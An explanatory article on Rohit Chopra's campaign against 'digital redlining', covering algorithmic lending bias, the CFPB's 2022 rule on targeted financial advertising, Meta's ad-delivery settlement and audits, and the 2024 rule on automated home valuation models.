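# Rohit Chopra on digital redlining, targeted advertising and automated home valuations

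## What Chopra meant by digital redlining

Digital redlining is Rohit Chopra's term for redlining caused by bias in algorithms, including those used for lending, advertising and home valuation. He used it throughout his time as director of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), from October 2021 until President Trump fired him in February 2025, as Bloomberg Government noted in *Newsom Taps Former CFPB Chief for California Consumer Watchdog* (2026). The CFPB is the federal regulator for mortgages, credit cards, student loans and other consumer financial products, with powers to write rules, examine banks and other lenders, and bring enforcement actions. Chopra had previously been a commissioner of the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection and competition agency.

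### Redlining and the law

Redlining means denying or discouraging credit in a neighbourhood because of the race or origin of the people who live there. The name goes back to the 1930s, when the government-sponsored Home Owners' Loan Corporation drew red lines around neighbourhoods with many Black or immigrant residents and deemed them hazardous credit risks (Martinez, 2021, *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data*). Congress outlawed the practice in 1968.

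Three federal laws are relevant to digital redlining today. The Consumer Financial Protection Act (CFPA), the part of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act that created the CFPB, bans unfair, deceptive or abusive acts or practices in consumer finance. A lender that advertises one interest rate and charges a higher one violates this ban. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in credit, so a bank may not refuse a loan because the applicant is a woman. The CFPB implements ECOA through Regulation B. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 bans discrimination in housing, including in mortgages, appraisals and housing advertisements, so it applies to an appraiser who marks down a house because its owners are Black. The CFPB enforces the CFPA and ECOA, while the housing department and the Justice Department enforce the Fair Housing Act.

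Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, as when a loan officer returns calls from White applicants and ignores Black ones. Disparate impact, also called the "effects test" in credit law, means disproportionate harm to a protected group from a neutral-looking practice that lacks sufficient justification, even if nobody intended the harm. Suppose a bank refuses every mortgage below $100,000. If homes in the city's Black neighbourhoods are cheaper, the bank will turn away far more Black applicants, and it would need a good business reason for the cut-off.

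Disparate impact matters for algorithms because a company can leave race out of a model and still get results that differ sharply by race. Americans for Financial Reform (2026), an advocacy group, gives automated underwriting and neighbourhood-based pricing as typical cases. Chopra gave all the speeches below before April 2026, when the CFPB dropped disparate impact from its ECOA rule. Bloomberg Government covered the change in *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026).

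### From Memphis to home valuations

Chopra raised digital redlining in his first month in office, at a press conference about redlining of the older kind. In October 2021 the CFPB, the Justice Department and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, announced an enforcement action against Trustmark National Bank. Chopra, in *Remarks of Director Rohit Chopra at a Joint DOJ, CFPB, and OCC Press Conference*, described the bank's conduct in Memphis as "a form of redlining that we have seen for decades", in which a lender discourages people in certain neighbourhoods from applying because of race. To show how long the damage lasts, he cited a 2018 study that put the median home in formerly redlined areas at $276,000, against $325,000 in the areas around them. (The mapmakers often marked down places that were already poor, so that gap is not a clean measure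 of what redlining did.)

Beyond the Trustmark case, Chopra said the CFPB would watch for digital redlining, "disguised through so-called neutral algorithms", because technology companies and financial institutions were using large stores of data to decide who gets a loan and who sees an advertisement. He did not accuse Trustmark of digital redlining or mention valuation algorithms.

On 28 October 2021, Chopra raised the point about advertising before the Senate Banking Committee. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Chopra Calls for Parity Between Banks, 'Big Tech'; Warns Against 'Discriminatory Algorithms'* (2021), he objected to a system in which banks must follow the rules while Facebook and other companies with "mysterious black box algorithms" escape accountability. He said those companies held "treasure troves of data" for algorithmic targeting. His argument was partly about competition.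 A local bank that chooses its customers by race breaks the law, and Chopra wanted the same standard for a technology company that chooses customers for a lender. He developed the idea in an August 2022 speech to state attorneys general.

Chopra gave his fullest definition in April 2023, when several federal agencies issued a joint statement on automated systems. In *Director Chopra's Prepared Remarks on the Interagency Enforcement Policy Statement*, he defined digital redlining as redlining that results from bias in "lending or home valuation algorithms" and other technology sold as artificial intelligence. The definition itself now included home valuation, and he promised a rule on it, which six agencies completed in 2024. He discussed advertising separately in the same speech and pointed to guidance the CFPB had already published.

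*Director Chopra's Prepared Remarks at Justice Department Interagency Event in Newark* also distinguishes digital redlining from exclusion by mortgage lenders. Chopra gave the speech in Newark, New Jersey, eighteen months after Attorney General Merrick Garland announced a federal campaign against redlining, and cited a case against Trident Mortgage Company as an example of exclusion by a lender. He then described discriminatory targeting, or "reverse redlining", in which a company seeks out a protected group to sell it harmful credit. His example was Health Career Institute, a for-profit college. Students alleged that it had recruited them by race for a nursing course that most would need loans to pay for, then changed the grading and graduation rules so that they had to repeat and pay for semesters they had already completed. The CFPB filed a statement in that case arguing that ECOA covers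 every part of a person's dealings with a creditor, including such targeting.

The Newark distinction matters especially for advertising because the same software can keep good mortgage offers from Black households and direct bad ones to them. Chopra said the agencies would pursue discriminatory targeting "by individuals and by algorithms".

### The argument

Chopra reasoned that companies build their models from records of past decisions and behaviour, and that if discrimination shaped those records, a model can learn to repeat it. The agencies' later *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (Justice Department, 2024) adds that datasets may be unrepresentative or carry historical bias, and that a system may pick up correlations between ordinary data and a protected characteristic. A postcode, for instance, can stand in for race. How far this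 happens depends on what the model predicts. A model trained to imitate loan officers will copy their prejudices. One trained on whether borrowers repaid may not, although it will have little data on people nobody lent to.

He then criticized the algorithms' opacity. When outsiders find racial gaps, mortgage companies answer that the researchers lack the data that goes into the algorithms. Chopra said this answer "illuminates the problem", because the algorithms are "black boxes behind brick walls" that neither consumers nor regulators can check. Opacity is a good reason to demand access and explanations, but it is weaker as evidence of discrimination, since a model that outsiders can't inspect might be fair or unfair.

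He thought the pace of adoption made both problems more urgent. At the Trustmark event he compared it with "robo-signing", the scandal after the 2008 financial crisis in which mortgage companies signed foreclosure papers in bulk without checking them, and warned of "robo-discrimination". He gave no figures for how fast lenders were automating decisions.

The legal conclusion was the firmest part of Chopra's case. "There is no exemption in our nation's civil rights laws for new technologies", he said in April 2023. On this view, a company is responsible for a discriminatory decision whether a clerk or a computer made it, so regulators did not need to wait for Congress to pass a law on AI. He added that companies that break the law also hurt the law-abiding start-ups competing with them.

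At the Trustmark event, Chopra conceded that "algorithms can help remove bias", though he thought black box underwriting models were failing to do so. In April 2023 he said that better methods of valuation, lending and marketing were "not inherently bad". He was more skeptical in 2024, when he said in *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra at the Congressional Black Caucus* that people sometimes claim algorithms can take bias out of the equation, "but they can't", because it can be "baked into the data". His earlier position is easier to defend, because a model that ignores race may well treat applicants more evenly than a biased loan officer would, even if it inherits some bias from its data.

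### The 80% figure

Most of this argument is about what algorithms could do. Chopra relied on one statistic as evidence of what they were doing. In both October 2021 and April 2023, he said that a statistical analysis of 2 million mortgage applications had found Black families 80% more likely "to be denied by an algorithm" than White families with similar financial and credit backgrounds. He did not name the study, and his 2023 footnote for the passage referred to his own Trustmark speech.

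The numbers match those in an investigation that the news organisation The Markup published in August 2021, two months before the Trustmark event. The Associated Press distributed the article, and The Markup counted more than 250 outlets that had run it within days.

Martinez, one of its two reporters, described the method. The data came from the application records that most lenders must report to the government under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA). From more than 17 million records for 2019, the reporters selected applications for conventional loans (those without government insurance) to buy a home of one to four units that the borrower meant to live in. They kept only those where the lender had made or denied the loan, which left 2,433,071 applications. They then ran a logistic regression, a technique that estimates how each of several factors changes the odds of a yes-or-no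 outcome. The model had 17 variables, including race, income, loan amount, property value, the ratio of debt payments to income, and the ratio of the loan to the home's value. With the other factors held constant, the result was 1.8 for Black applicants, 1.7 for Native American applicants, 1.5 for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants and 1.4 for Latino applicants.

These are ratios of odds, which differ a little from ratios of probability. If lenders deny 10 of every 100 White applicants, the odds of denial are 10 to 90, or about 0.11. Multiplying those odds by 1.8 gives 0.20 for Black applicants, or about 17 denials in every 100. On those assumptions, a Black applicant is roughly 67% more likely to be denied than a White applicant, rather than 80%.

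Chopra's phrase "by an algorithm" goes beyond the data. The Markup's headline referred to secret bias in mortgage-approval algorithms, but the public records show only the lender's final decision. They name the automated underwriting system the lender used but omit its recommendation, which lenders can override, so a loan officer could have produced some of the gap.

The study also did not compare families with similar credit backgrounds, because it had no credit scores or credit histories. The omission is serious. Martinez cites CFPB figures for 2019 in which Black applicants' median score was 694, nearly 60 points below White applicants'. On standard conventional loans, known as "conforming" loans, the gap was 35 points. The reason the data were missing also complicates the complaint about brick walls. Lenders do report credit scores and the automated system's decision to the government,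 but the CFPB itself withholds both from the public to protect applicants' privacy.

The Mortgage Bankers Association, responding to what it called The Markup's "flawed analysis", said that regulators, including the CFPB, had been clear that denial gaps in HMDA data alone cannot be used to assess fair lending. It also objected that the reporters had left out loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which serve people with lower credit scores and small down payments. Fairway Independent Mortgage Corporation, a lender with a large gap, said its own analysis, which controlled for credit, had found no significant difference between White applicants and applicants of colour.

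Martinez had partial answers. Black applicants obtained government-insured loans almost 65% of the time and conventional loans 61% of the time, while White applicants obtained either type about 75% of the time. The CFPB had also found higher denial rates for people of colour even when it held credit scores constant.

Using the confidential data, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) found in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* that minority applicants tend to have much lower credit scores and to borrow more relative to what they own. They are also less likely to be approved by the government's automated underwriting systems, which do not take race into account. Such measurable risk factors explained most of the racial gap in denials. The 80% figure therefore probably greatly overstates how differently lenders treat Black and White applicants with similar measurable risk.

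That finding bears mainly on disparate treatment. A race-blind system that relies on credit scores can still reject many more Black applicants. Disparate impact depends on whether the lender can justify using those scores or could have used a fairer method that worked as well, which a regression that controls for the scores does not show.

The figure concerns loan approval, so it cannot show bias in advertising or home valuation. People who never applied because they never saw a lender's advertisement do not appear in the data. The model also takes each property's value as given. If an algorithm had valued a Black family's home too low, the loan would have looked large relative to the home, and the regression would have treated that as an ordinary financial difference between applicants.

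### Since leaving office

Chopra became the first secretary of California's Business and Consumer Services Agency on 1 July 2026, according to *Governor Newsom swears in Rohit Chopra as Secretary* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2026). The agency oversees the departments that license the state's mortgage brokers and loan officers. A mortgage lawyer interviewed in *What Rohit Chopra's return to regulation means for California mortgage brokers* (Sexton, 2026) thought Chopra might choose to focus on AI, including brokers' use of it in marketing.

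His statements so far have had a different emphasis. Orrick's *Chopra says new California consumer protection agency will investigate AI* (2026) describes a blog post of 31 August 2026 in which he announced that the agency would investigate whether businesses use AI and chatbots to run scams, exploit consumers' data or get around licensing rules. On 16 November 2026 he told an audience in New York that "there is no AI exception", according to EconoTimes' *California Agency Considers Court Action Against Companies That Violate State Rules* (2026). The remark echoes his 2023 line about civil rights law, but this time he was talking about the licences that companies need to practise medicine or banking.

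## The 2022 rule on companies that target financial advertisements

On 10 August 2022 the CFPB issued an interpretive rule on digital advertising, *Limited Applicability of Consumer Financial Protection Act's "Time or Space" Exception*. An interpretive rule explains how an agency reads a law. The agency can issue one without first asking for public comment, and it does not have the force of law. The CFPB interpreted the CFPA as covering most companies that help lenders and banks decide which consumers see their advertisements. Under that reading, those companies would face the law's ban on unfair, deceptive or abusive acts or practices, as lenders already do.

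The same day, Chopra (2022) explained the rule to state attorneys general in Iowa, in *Director Chopra's Prepared Remarks at the 2022 National Association of Attorneys General*. He said companies that advertised in newspapers, on broadcasts or in the first banner advertisements were buying time or space. Today's platforms study the individual viewer and often earn money when that person clicks or buys, which he compared to a salesperson's commission. His main evidence was what he called the "Carson complaint", a charge that the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) brought against Facebook in March 2019 under Ben Carson, President Trump's housing secretary.

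### How a platform chooses who sees a loan advertisement

A platform first collects data about people. The CFPB's rule lists what they type when they register or search, their browsing history, their location, and records from data brokers. The platform then uses the data to infer interests and habits and to sort people into groups that an advertiser can select or exclude.

HUD's *Charge of Discrimination* describes what Facebook did next in two phases. In the targeting phase, the advertiser defined an "eligible audience". Facebook had provided a button for excluding men or women, and a map on which an advertiser could draw a red line around an area to exclude it. It had also offered hundreds of thousands of attributes, so an advertiser could exclude "moms of grade school kids" or people interested in "Hispanic Culture".

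An advertiser could also upload a list of its own customers, which Facebook called a Custom Audience. Facebook could then use that list to build a Lookalike Audience of other users who shared "common qualities" with those customers. If most of a lender's borrowers are White men, a search for similar people may well find more White men, even if the lender never mentions race or sex. HUD alleged that Facebook matched users by sex and by close proxies for other protected characteristics, such as the pages they visited and the places they went during the day.

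In the delivery phase, Facebook chose which eligible users would actually see the advertisement, largely by predicting who would respond. It does this through an auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula by which advertisements compete for each viewer:

Total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + advertisement quality score

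The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely the person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose a lender bids $10 a click, and the platform predicts that a man has a 2% chance of clicking and a woman a 1% chance. Leaving quality aside, the advertisement is worth 20 cents in the man's auction and 10 cents in the woman's. If a rival advertisement is worth 15 cents in both auctions, the man will see the lender's advertisement and the woman will see the rival's, even though the lender asked to reach both.

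HUD alleged that advertisers could not easily get around this. If an advertiser targeted a group the system was leaving out, the system would generally still not deliver the advertisement to people it predicted were unlikely to respond. According to the charge, which is an accusation that a judge has yet to test, housing advertisements were reaching audiences of tens of thousands that were nearly all men or nearly all women. HUD gave no comparable figures for race.

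### How the Facebook case ended

Facebook chose to have the charge heard in federal court, so HUD referred it to the Justice Department. The department sued the company, by then called Meta, on 21 June 2022 and announced a settlement the same day, so no judge tested the charge. It was the department's first case against algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. The department alleged disparate treatment, saying Meta had designed algorithms that relied on protected characteristics, and disparate impact, saying the results differed between groups.

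Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Act allowed. It agreed to stop using Special Ad Audience, its renamed lookalike tool for housing advertisements, and not to offer housing advertisers targeting options that describe or relate to protected characteristics. It also had to change how it delivered housing advertisements. The Justice Department's agreement with Meta refers to homes and residential mortgages, but not to credit cards or car loans.

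Meta addressed the delivery problem with the Variance Reduction System, which adjusts an advertiser's bids while an advertisement is running. If women are seeing too few of a lender's advertisements, the system can raise the bid for users like them. "Variance" here is the share of showings that would have to move between groups for the actual audience to match the eligible one. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, and 60% of showings go to women, the variance is 10%.

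In January 2023 the Justice Department and Meta agreed on targets for housing advertisements. By the end of that year, variance had to be no more than 10% for sex in 91.7% of the advertisements covered, and for estimated race or ethnicity in 81.0%. The agreement provided for court oversight until 27 June 2026. The consulting firm Guidehouse checked compliance and had issued five reports by the end of 2024, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc*. But Meta pays Guidehouse, which works from totals that Meta supplies and runs no test advertisements of its own.

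### What outside tests found

Imana and colleagues tested the Variance Reduction System by placing the same advertisement twice, once labelled as housing, which switches the system on, and once without the label. They used six advertisements, for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. They built audiences with equal numbers of Black and White men and women, using North Carolina voter records, which list race. Each advertisement ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. They made 36 such comparisons, half measuring race and half sex.

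Without the system, variance by race exceeded 10% in all 18 comparisons. With it, variance fell below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex was already under 5% in 15 of 18 comparisons. So personalized delivery skewed these audiences by race even though the advertiser had asked for balanced ones, and Meta's fix largely worked by the settlement's measure.

Advertisements under the system reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each thousand people rose by 12.02%. In four of six comparisons using the hair advertisement, fewer people in both groups saw it. The settlement's measure also counts showings rather than people, so an advertisement that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has no variance by sex.

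The credit results are the most relevant to the CFPB's rule. Meta had said in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that it would voluntarily extend the system to advertisements for credit and employment. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair advertisement as housing, about 43% to 44% of its viewers were Black. With a credit or employment label the share was 55% to 60%, close to the 60% to 65% with no label. The test was small, with one advertisement shown to three audiences, and a hair product may attract different viewers from a loan. Still, the results suggest that Meta applied the fix less strictly where no court required it.

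Imana and colleagues cite an earlier audit by Sapiezynski and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion. Meta had replaced its lookalike tool with Special Ad Audience for housing ads after a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, an advocacy group, and the audit found that demographic bias persisted.

These tests are direct evidence for Chopra's argument about advertising because they hold the advertiser's choices fixed, which isolates the platform's role. They don't measure how many people miss a good loan because they never saw it advertised, and someone who misses an advertisement may still find the lender through a search.

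### The legal test

The CFPB's rule uses the term "covered person" for a company, such as a mortgage lender, that offers or provides a consumer financial product or service. The CFPB noted that a platform might itself be a covered person because of how it collects and analyzes consumer data, but the rule relies on a different category, the service provider.

A service provider supplies "a material service to a covered person" in connection with a consumer financial product. The CFPB relied on dictionary definitions to interpret "material" as significant or important. It reasoned that finding customers is a large part of offering a loan, and that lenders' own marketing departments have traditionally done it. It also compared targeting to lead generation, which means finding prospective borrowers and selling their details to lenders. In 2015 it had sued a lead generator, D and D Marketing,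 as a service provider.

Under the CFPA's time or space exception, a company is not a service provider "solely" because it sells a covered person time or space for an advertisement "through print, newspaper, or electronic media". The CFPB relied mainly on the word "solely". If a company sells space and also chooses the audience, the exception covers only the sale of space.

The CFPB treated a company as doing more than selling advertising space if it was "materially involved in the development of content strategy", meaning that it identifies or selects prospective customers, or selects or places content to affect how consumers engage, including whether they buy. That phrase is not in the CFPA's definition of a service provider. The CFPB took its definition of "content strategy" from a 2016 article on a government website about web design, which is a weak source for a legal test. The test's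 validity still depends on the statutory words "material" and "solely".

Suppose a lender wants to advertise a personal loan and buys advertisements in four ways.

| What the lender buys | What the platform decides | Does the exception apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Space on a page about budgeting that the lender has picked, visible to every visitor | Nothing about the audience | Typically yes |
| An audience of people in Ohio who have searched for loans | Which people fit, and which of them see the advertisement | No |
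| Advertisements to 5,000 people whom the lender names | When each person sees it, to increase the response | No |
| An audience that the platform suggests | Who the likely borrowers are | No |

In the Ohio case, the lender has described its audience, but the platform still uses its data and algorithms to pick the individuals. The rule extends furthest in the case of the 5,000 named people, because the lender has chosen everyone and the platform controls only the timing. The CFPB acknowledged that a newspaper or radio station might advise a business on when to advertise, but said the business usually made the decision. When the platform suggests the audience, it does much the same work as a lead generator.

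The rule is less clear about a platform that places a loan advertisement beside an article on mortgages without using any personal data. The CFPB said that such "contextual" advertising resembles traditional advertising, but in its example of an exempt purchase, the lender chooses the page rather than the platform.

### From coverage to liability

Anyone suing a company that qualifies as a service provider would still have to prove a violation of the CFPA. A platform that finds customers for an honest, fairly priced loan may not be breaking any law. Chopra told the attorneys general that platforms would be liable where there was "misconduct" involving consumer financial products, and that states could bring the cases.

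The rule addressed discrimination in footnote 10, which said that it "may constitute an unfair act or practice" and cited the CFPB's examination manual, revised in March 2022. Under the CFPA, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. People who never see an offer for a cheap loan because an algorithm excluded them may have suffered such an injury, and they could hardly have avoided it. On this theory, the CFPB could act against discrimination in products other than credit, such as bank accounts, where ECOA does not apply.

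In response to the footnote, Morrison Foerster's *CFPB Puts Digital Marketers on Notice* advised digital marketing companies to consider adding anti-discrimination measures to their compliance programmes, because the manual suggested that service providers should be ready to show how they assess discriminatory outcomes.

The US Chamber of Commerce and several banking associations sued over the manual in September 2022. They argued that Congress had let the CFPB enforce anti-discrimination principles only in specific circumstances, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Texas federal district court invalidates CFPB exam manual changes* (2023). On 8 September 2023 a federal district court in Texas agreed and struck down the revision. According to Jones Day's *Federal Court Rejects CFPB's Novel Use of "Unfair, Deceptive, or Abusive Acts"*, the court held that the CFPB's power over unfair practices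 did not extend to discrimination, and that Congress must clearly grant an agency authority over questions of such economic or political significance. The court also found the CFPB's funding unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court upheld that funding in another case in May 2024.

Manatt's *CFPB Loses Major UDAAP Case* notes that the court barred the CFPB from using its theory against members of the seven groups that had sued. The lawsuit was about the manual, so the 2022 advertising rule stayed in place. A platform could still be a service provider, but footnote 10 could no longer rely on the manual it cited. The court's objection is strong because Congress had written a separate law on credit discrimination, with its own list of protected characteristics, and the CFPB was claiming a much wider power from a general word. But the definition of unfairness is broad, and its wording does not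 exclude injuries caused by discrimination.

Other legal routes remain. For mortgage advertisements, the government can use the Fair Housing Act directly against a platform, as it did with Meta. ECOA still applies to lenders, although the CFPB's rule under it no longer covers disparate impact. States have their own laws on unfair practices, and Chopra pointed out that Washington State had used its law against Facebook for letting advertisers target or exclude people by certain immutable characteristics. A platform that directed deceptive loan offers at a Black neighbourhood might also face a deception claim, which would not require proof of discrimination.

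### The industry's objections

ACA International (2022), a trade association for debt collectors, complained that the CFPB had published the rule "without stakeholder input". The Federal Register's *Limited Applicability of Consumer Financial Protection Act's "Time or Space" Exception* (2022) gives the CFPB's answer that the Administrative Procedure Act exempts interpretive rules from public comment. The exemption covers only rules that explain what a law already means, and the "content strategy" test gave critics some reason to say that this rule did more. Comments might also have forced the CFPB to settle the question of contextual advertising.

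The law firm Venable objected to the rule's substance in *CFPB Warning to Consumer Financial Services Digital Marketing Providers* (2022), pointing out that behavioural advertising was already well developed when Congress wrote the exception in 2010. The Federal Trade Commission had held a workshop on it in 2007 and published a staff report in 2009. If Congress knew that companies targeted online advertisements and still exempted "electronic media", it may have meant to exempt targeted advertising too.

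In its rule, the CFPB used the neighbouring words "print" and "newspaper" to interpret "electronic media" as advertising of the kind that traditional media sold. It also relied on a nearby exception for "ministerial" services, meaning routine support such as a bank's broadband connection. It conceded that newspapers had always done a little targeting, for instance by selling space in local editions or placing financial advertisements in the financial pages, but considered this too slight to count.

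Venable's history weakens the comparison with newspapers more than it weakens the argument based on the word "solely", because a Congress that knew about targeting could have chosen that word to exclude targeting from the exception. The CFPB's reading seems better when a platform suggests the audience, but it is harder to defend when the lender names every recipient and the platform only chooses what time the ad appears.

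### Withdrawal in 2025

The CFPB withdrew the rule on 12 May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. In *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), Russell Vought, the acting director, gave three reasons. The CFPB would now issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced compliance burdens. It was also cutting back enforcement, so it needed less guidance. Finally, companies had no strong claim to rely on documents that were generally not binding.

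Vought said that many of the documents misinterpreted the law, but he did not say that the advertising rule was one of them. He called the withdrawal "not necessarily final," but the CFPB would not enforce or rely on any of the documents while it reviewed them.

The withdrawal did not change the CFPA, which still contains the definition of a service provider and the word "solely", so lawyers can still make the CFPB's old argument in court. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), an advocacy group that publishes legal guides, argues that the reasoning in the withdrawn guidance is as persuasive as before, because judges look for the best reading of a law, whoever proposes it. It adds that a future director could restore the documents as easily as Vought removed them. NCLC is probably right about the law, but platforms have less to fear from the argument now that the federal regulator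 has stopped making it.

State attorneys general can still sue under the CFPA. In his notice, Vought cited the section that gives them this power as a reason the CFPB could do less. The notice also withdrew a May 2022 interpretive rule in which the CFPB had set out the extent of that power, and the agency formally rescinded the rule three days later. An attorney general who sued a platform under the CFPA would therefore have to persuade a court, without the CFPB's support, that the platform was a service provider and had broken the law.

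## The 2024 rule on automated home valuations

An automated valuation model (AVM) is a computer model that estimates a home's value. In August 2024, six federal agencies, including the CFPB, published a rule on the AVMs that mortgage companies use to value a borrower's main home. Unlike the 2022 advertising rule, the 2024 rule carries out a specific order from Congress, went through public comment and has the force of law.

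### How an AVM values a home

A human appraiser looks at a property and judges which recent sales are comparable. An automated valuation model relies on formulas instead, as the CFPB's *Algorithms, artificial intelligence, and fairness in home appraisals* explains. The final rule, *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (Federal Register, 2024), quotes bank regulators' description of a model as having three parts, which take in data, turn it into an estimate, and report the result.

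The data are mainly property records, such as floor area, age and number of bathrooms, and the prices of homes that have already sold. From those sales the model calculates how much each feature adds to a price or takes away. Suppose homes in one area sell for about $120 a square foot, a second bathroom adds $12,000, and a busy road takes off $4,000. A house of 1,600 square feet with two bathrooms on a busy road would come out at:

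1,600 × $120 + $12,000 − $4,000 = $200,000

Real models have many more variables, and some use machine learning to find the patterns. Nobody inspects the home, so an AVM won't account for a new kitchen or a leaking roof unless it is in the records.

An AVM usually reports a margin of error or a confidence score with its estimate. Suppose its estimates for homes worth $200,000 follow a bell curve centred on that price, with a standard deviation of 8%, or $16,000. About two-thirds would fall between $184,000 and $216,000, and about one in six below $184,000. The margin tends to be narrow where many similar homes have sold recently, and wide for unusual homes and in rural areas.

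Lenders use AVMs for home equity loans, for changes to existing mortgages, and for "evaluations", the simpler valuations that banks may use when regulations don't require an appraisal. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, use them to decide when to waive an appraisal. The lender submits the loan file with the contract price or, for a refinancing, its own estimate of the home's value. Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac then uses its models, which may include an AVM, to test whether that figure is acceptable. If it is, and the loan meets the other conditions, the company offers to waive the appraisal.

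McNamara (2026) reports in *Waivers, AUS are lenders' hedge against any UAD 3.6 crunch* that the lenders AnnieMac and Lower were relying on such waivers in September 2026. They hoped to avoid higher fees and delays as a new format for appraisal reports shrank an ageing pool of appraisers.

### What an error costs

Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $200,000 for a home and the lender will lend 80% of its value. If the AVM's estimate is $200,000, the loan is $160,000 and the buyer pays the other $40,000. If the estimate is $184,000, the loan falls to $147,200 and the buyer must pay $52,800, $12,800 more. The buyer could ask for an appraisal, negotiate a lower price, or look for a lender willing to lend a larger share, probably with mortgage insurance. All of these take time or money, and the seller may not wait.

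Estimates that are too high also do harm. The CFPB warned that they can lock owners into mortgages they can't afford and make foreclosure more likely. If an AVM values a $200,000 home at $216,000 and the owner refinances for 80% of that estimate, the loan is $172,800. That is 86.4% of what the home would sell for, which leaves the owner with less equity if they have to sell.

### From Congress to the final rule

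Congress ordered the rule in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, eleven years before Chopra became director of the CFPB. The Act added section 1125 to a 1989 banking law. That section defines an automated valuation model (AVM) as any computer model that mortgage originators or secondary market issuers use to value the home securing a mortgage. It also requires six agencies to write quality control standards for AVMs. Three of them oversee banks: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The others are the National Credit Union Administration, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which oversees Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and the CFPB.

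The agencies had not proposed a rule when Chopra took office. On 23 February 2022 the CFPB published an outline of options, which ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB Outlines Automated Valuation Model Rulemaking Proposals* (2022) described as the next step in the joint rulemaking. All six agencies proposed a rule in June 2023 and received about 50 comments. The OCC, the FDIC and the CFPB approved the final version first, and the other three had done so by 17 July 2024, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Federal agencies finalize rule on automated valuation models* (2024). The Federal Register published it on 7 August. The agencies called the final rule "substantially similar" to the proposal in a joint release, FHFA's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Help Ensure Credibility and Integrity* (2024).

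Chopra therefore revived a task that Congress had set, and he needed other agencies to complete it. The CFPB published the 2022 outline and put its own version of the rule into Regulation Z, its main rule on consumer lending disclosures. The other agencies each adopted the rule for the institutions they regulate. As CFPB director, Chopra also held one of the five seats on the FDIC's board.

The CFPB was much blunter about bias than its partners. In a June 2023 post, it argued that AVMs could make bias harder to remove because they cloak it "in a false mantle of objectivity", but conceded that the proposed safeguards were "not a panacea". When it approved the final rule in June 2024, it repeated in another post that computer models can't remove bias from valuations, a point Chopra also made at the Congressional Black Caucus that year. The CFPB presented the rule as part of its wider effort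 to apply existing laws to AI.

In the final rule, the six agencies jointly took a more balanced view. They warned that AVMs could repeat historical patterns of discrimination, and that a single biased model could do widespread harm because it values so many homes. But they acknowledged that AVMs could reduce human bias, since the models arguably leave less to a person's discretion than an appraisal does.

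### Which valuations the rule covers

The rule applies to "credit decisions" and "covered securitization determinations". A credit decision is about whether to make, change or end a mortgage, and on what terms. A covered securitization determination is a decision to waive an appraisal, or one made in preparing and selling new securities backed by mortgages.

| What the AVM is for | Does the rule apply? |
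|---|---|
| Deciding whether to make a mortgage, and how large | Yes |
| Modifying a mortgage, or cutting or suspending a home equity credit line | Yes |
| Preparing an evaluation in place of an appraisal | Yes |
| Deciding whether to waive an appraisal | Yes, to the company that grants the waiver |
| Giving homes a new or revised value when issuing mortgage-backed securities | Yes |
| Monitoring loans the lender already holds | No |
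| Reviewing a completed appraisal or evaluation | No |
| Helping a licensed or certified appraiser prepare an appraisal | No |

The agencies based these lines on the wording of section 1125, which concerns models that "determine" a home's value. They took this to exclude models that only monitor or check a value someone has already determined. Whether the rule applies therefore depends mainly on why a bank runs the model. If a bank runs an AVM in March to approve a home equity credit line, the rule applies. It does not apply if the bank reruns the AVM on the same house in June to update its records, but it applies again in September if the bank uses the AVM to decide whether to freeze the line.

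Some commenters wanted the rule to cover reviews, partly so that lenders would catch discriminatory valuations. Excluding reviews leaves a gap because, as the agencies acknowledged, they generally take place before a lender gives final approval to a loan. A faulty AVM used in a review could therefore lead the lender to doubt a sound appraisal and offer the borrower less.

The case for leaving appraisers out of the rule is stronger. Professional standards already require them to reach a conclusion they can support without the AVM, and a lender would struggle to check the software of every independent appraiser it hires. One commenter still thought that AVMs without quality controls could mislead appraisers.

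The home must be the borrower's principal dwelling and have one to four units. Condominiums and manufactured homes that aren't fixed to land count, but holiday homes do not. The rule also covers a business loan if the borrower's home secures it.

### Who must comply

The rule applies to mortgage originators and secondary market issuers only if they make the decisions it covers, either themselves or through another company. A mortgage originator is anyone who, for payment, takes a mortgage application, helps a consumer apply, or offers or negotiates the terms. This includes banks, credit unions and other mortgage lenders. A secondary market issuer, such as Fannie Mae, packages mortgages into securities for investors.

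The rule does not directly bind the vendors that build and sell AVMs, so a lender that buys one remains responsible for it. Several commenters wanted the rule to cover vendors because lenders cannot control how vendors design their models. Some suggested supervising vendors as service providers, the category the 2022 advertising rule relied on. The agencies replied that section 1125 applies to originators and issuers, and that lenders could work with vendors on compliance as they do under other rules.

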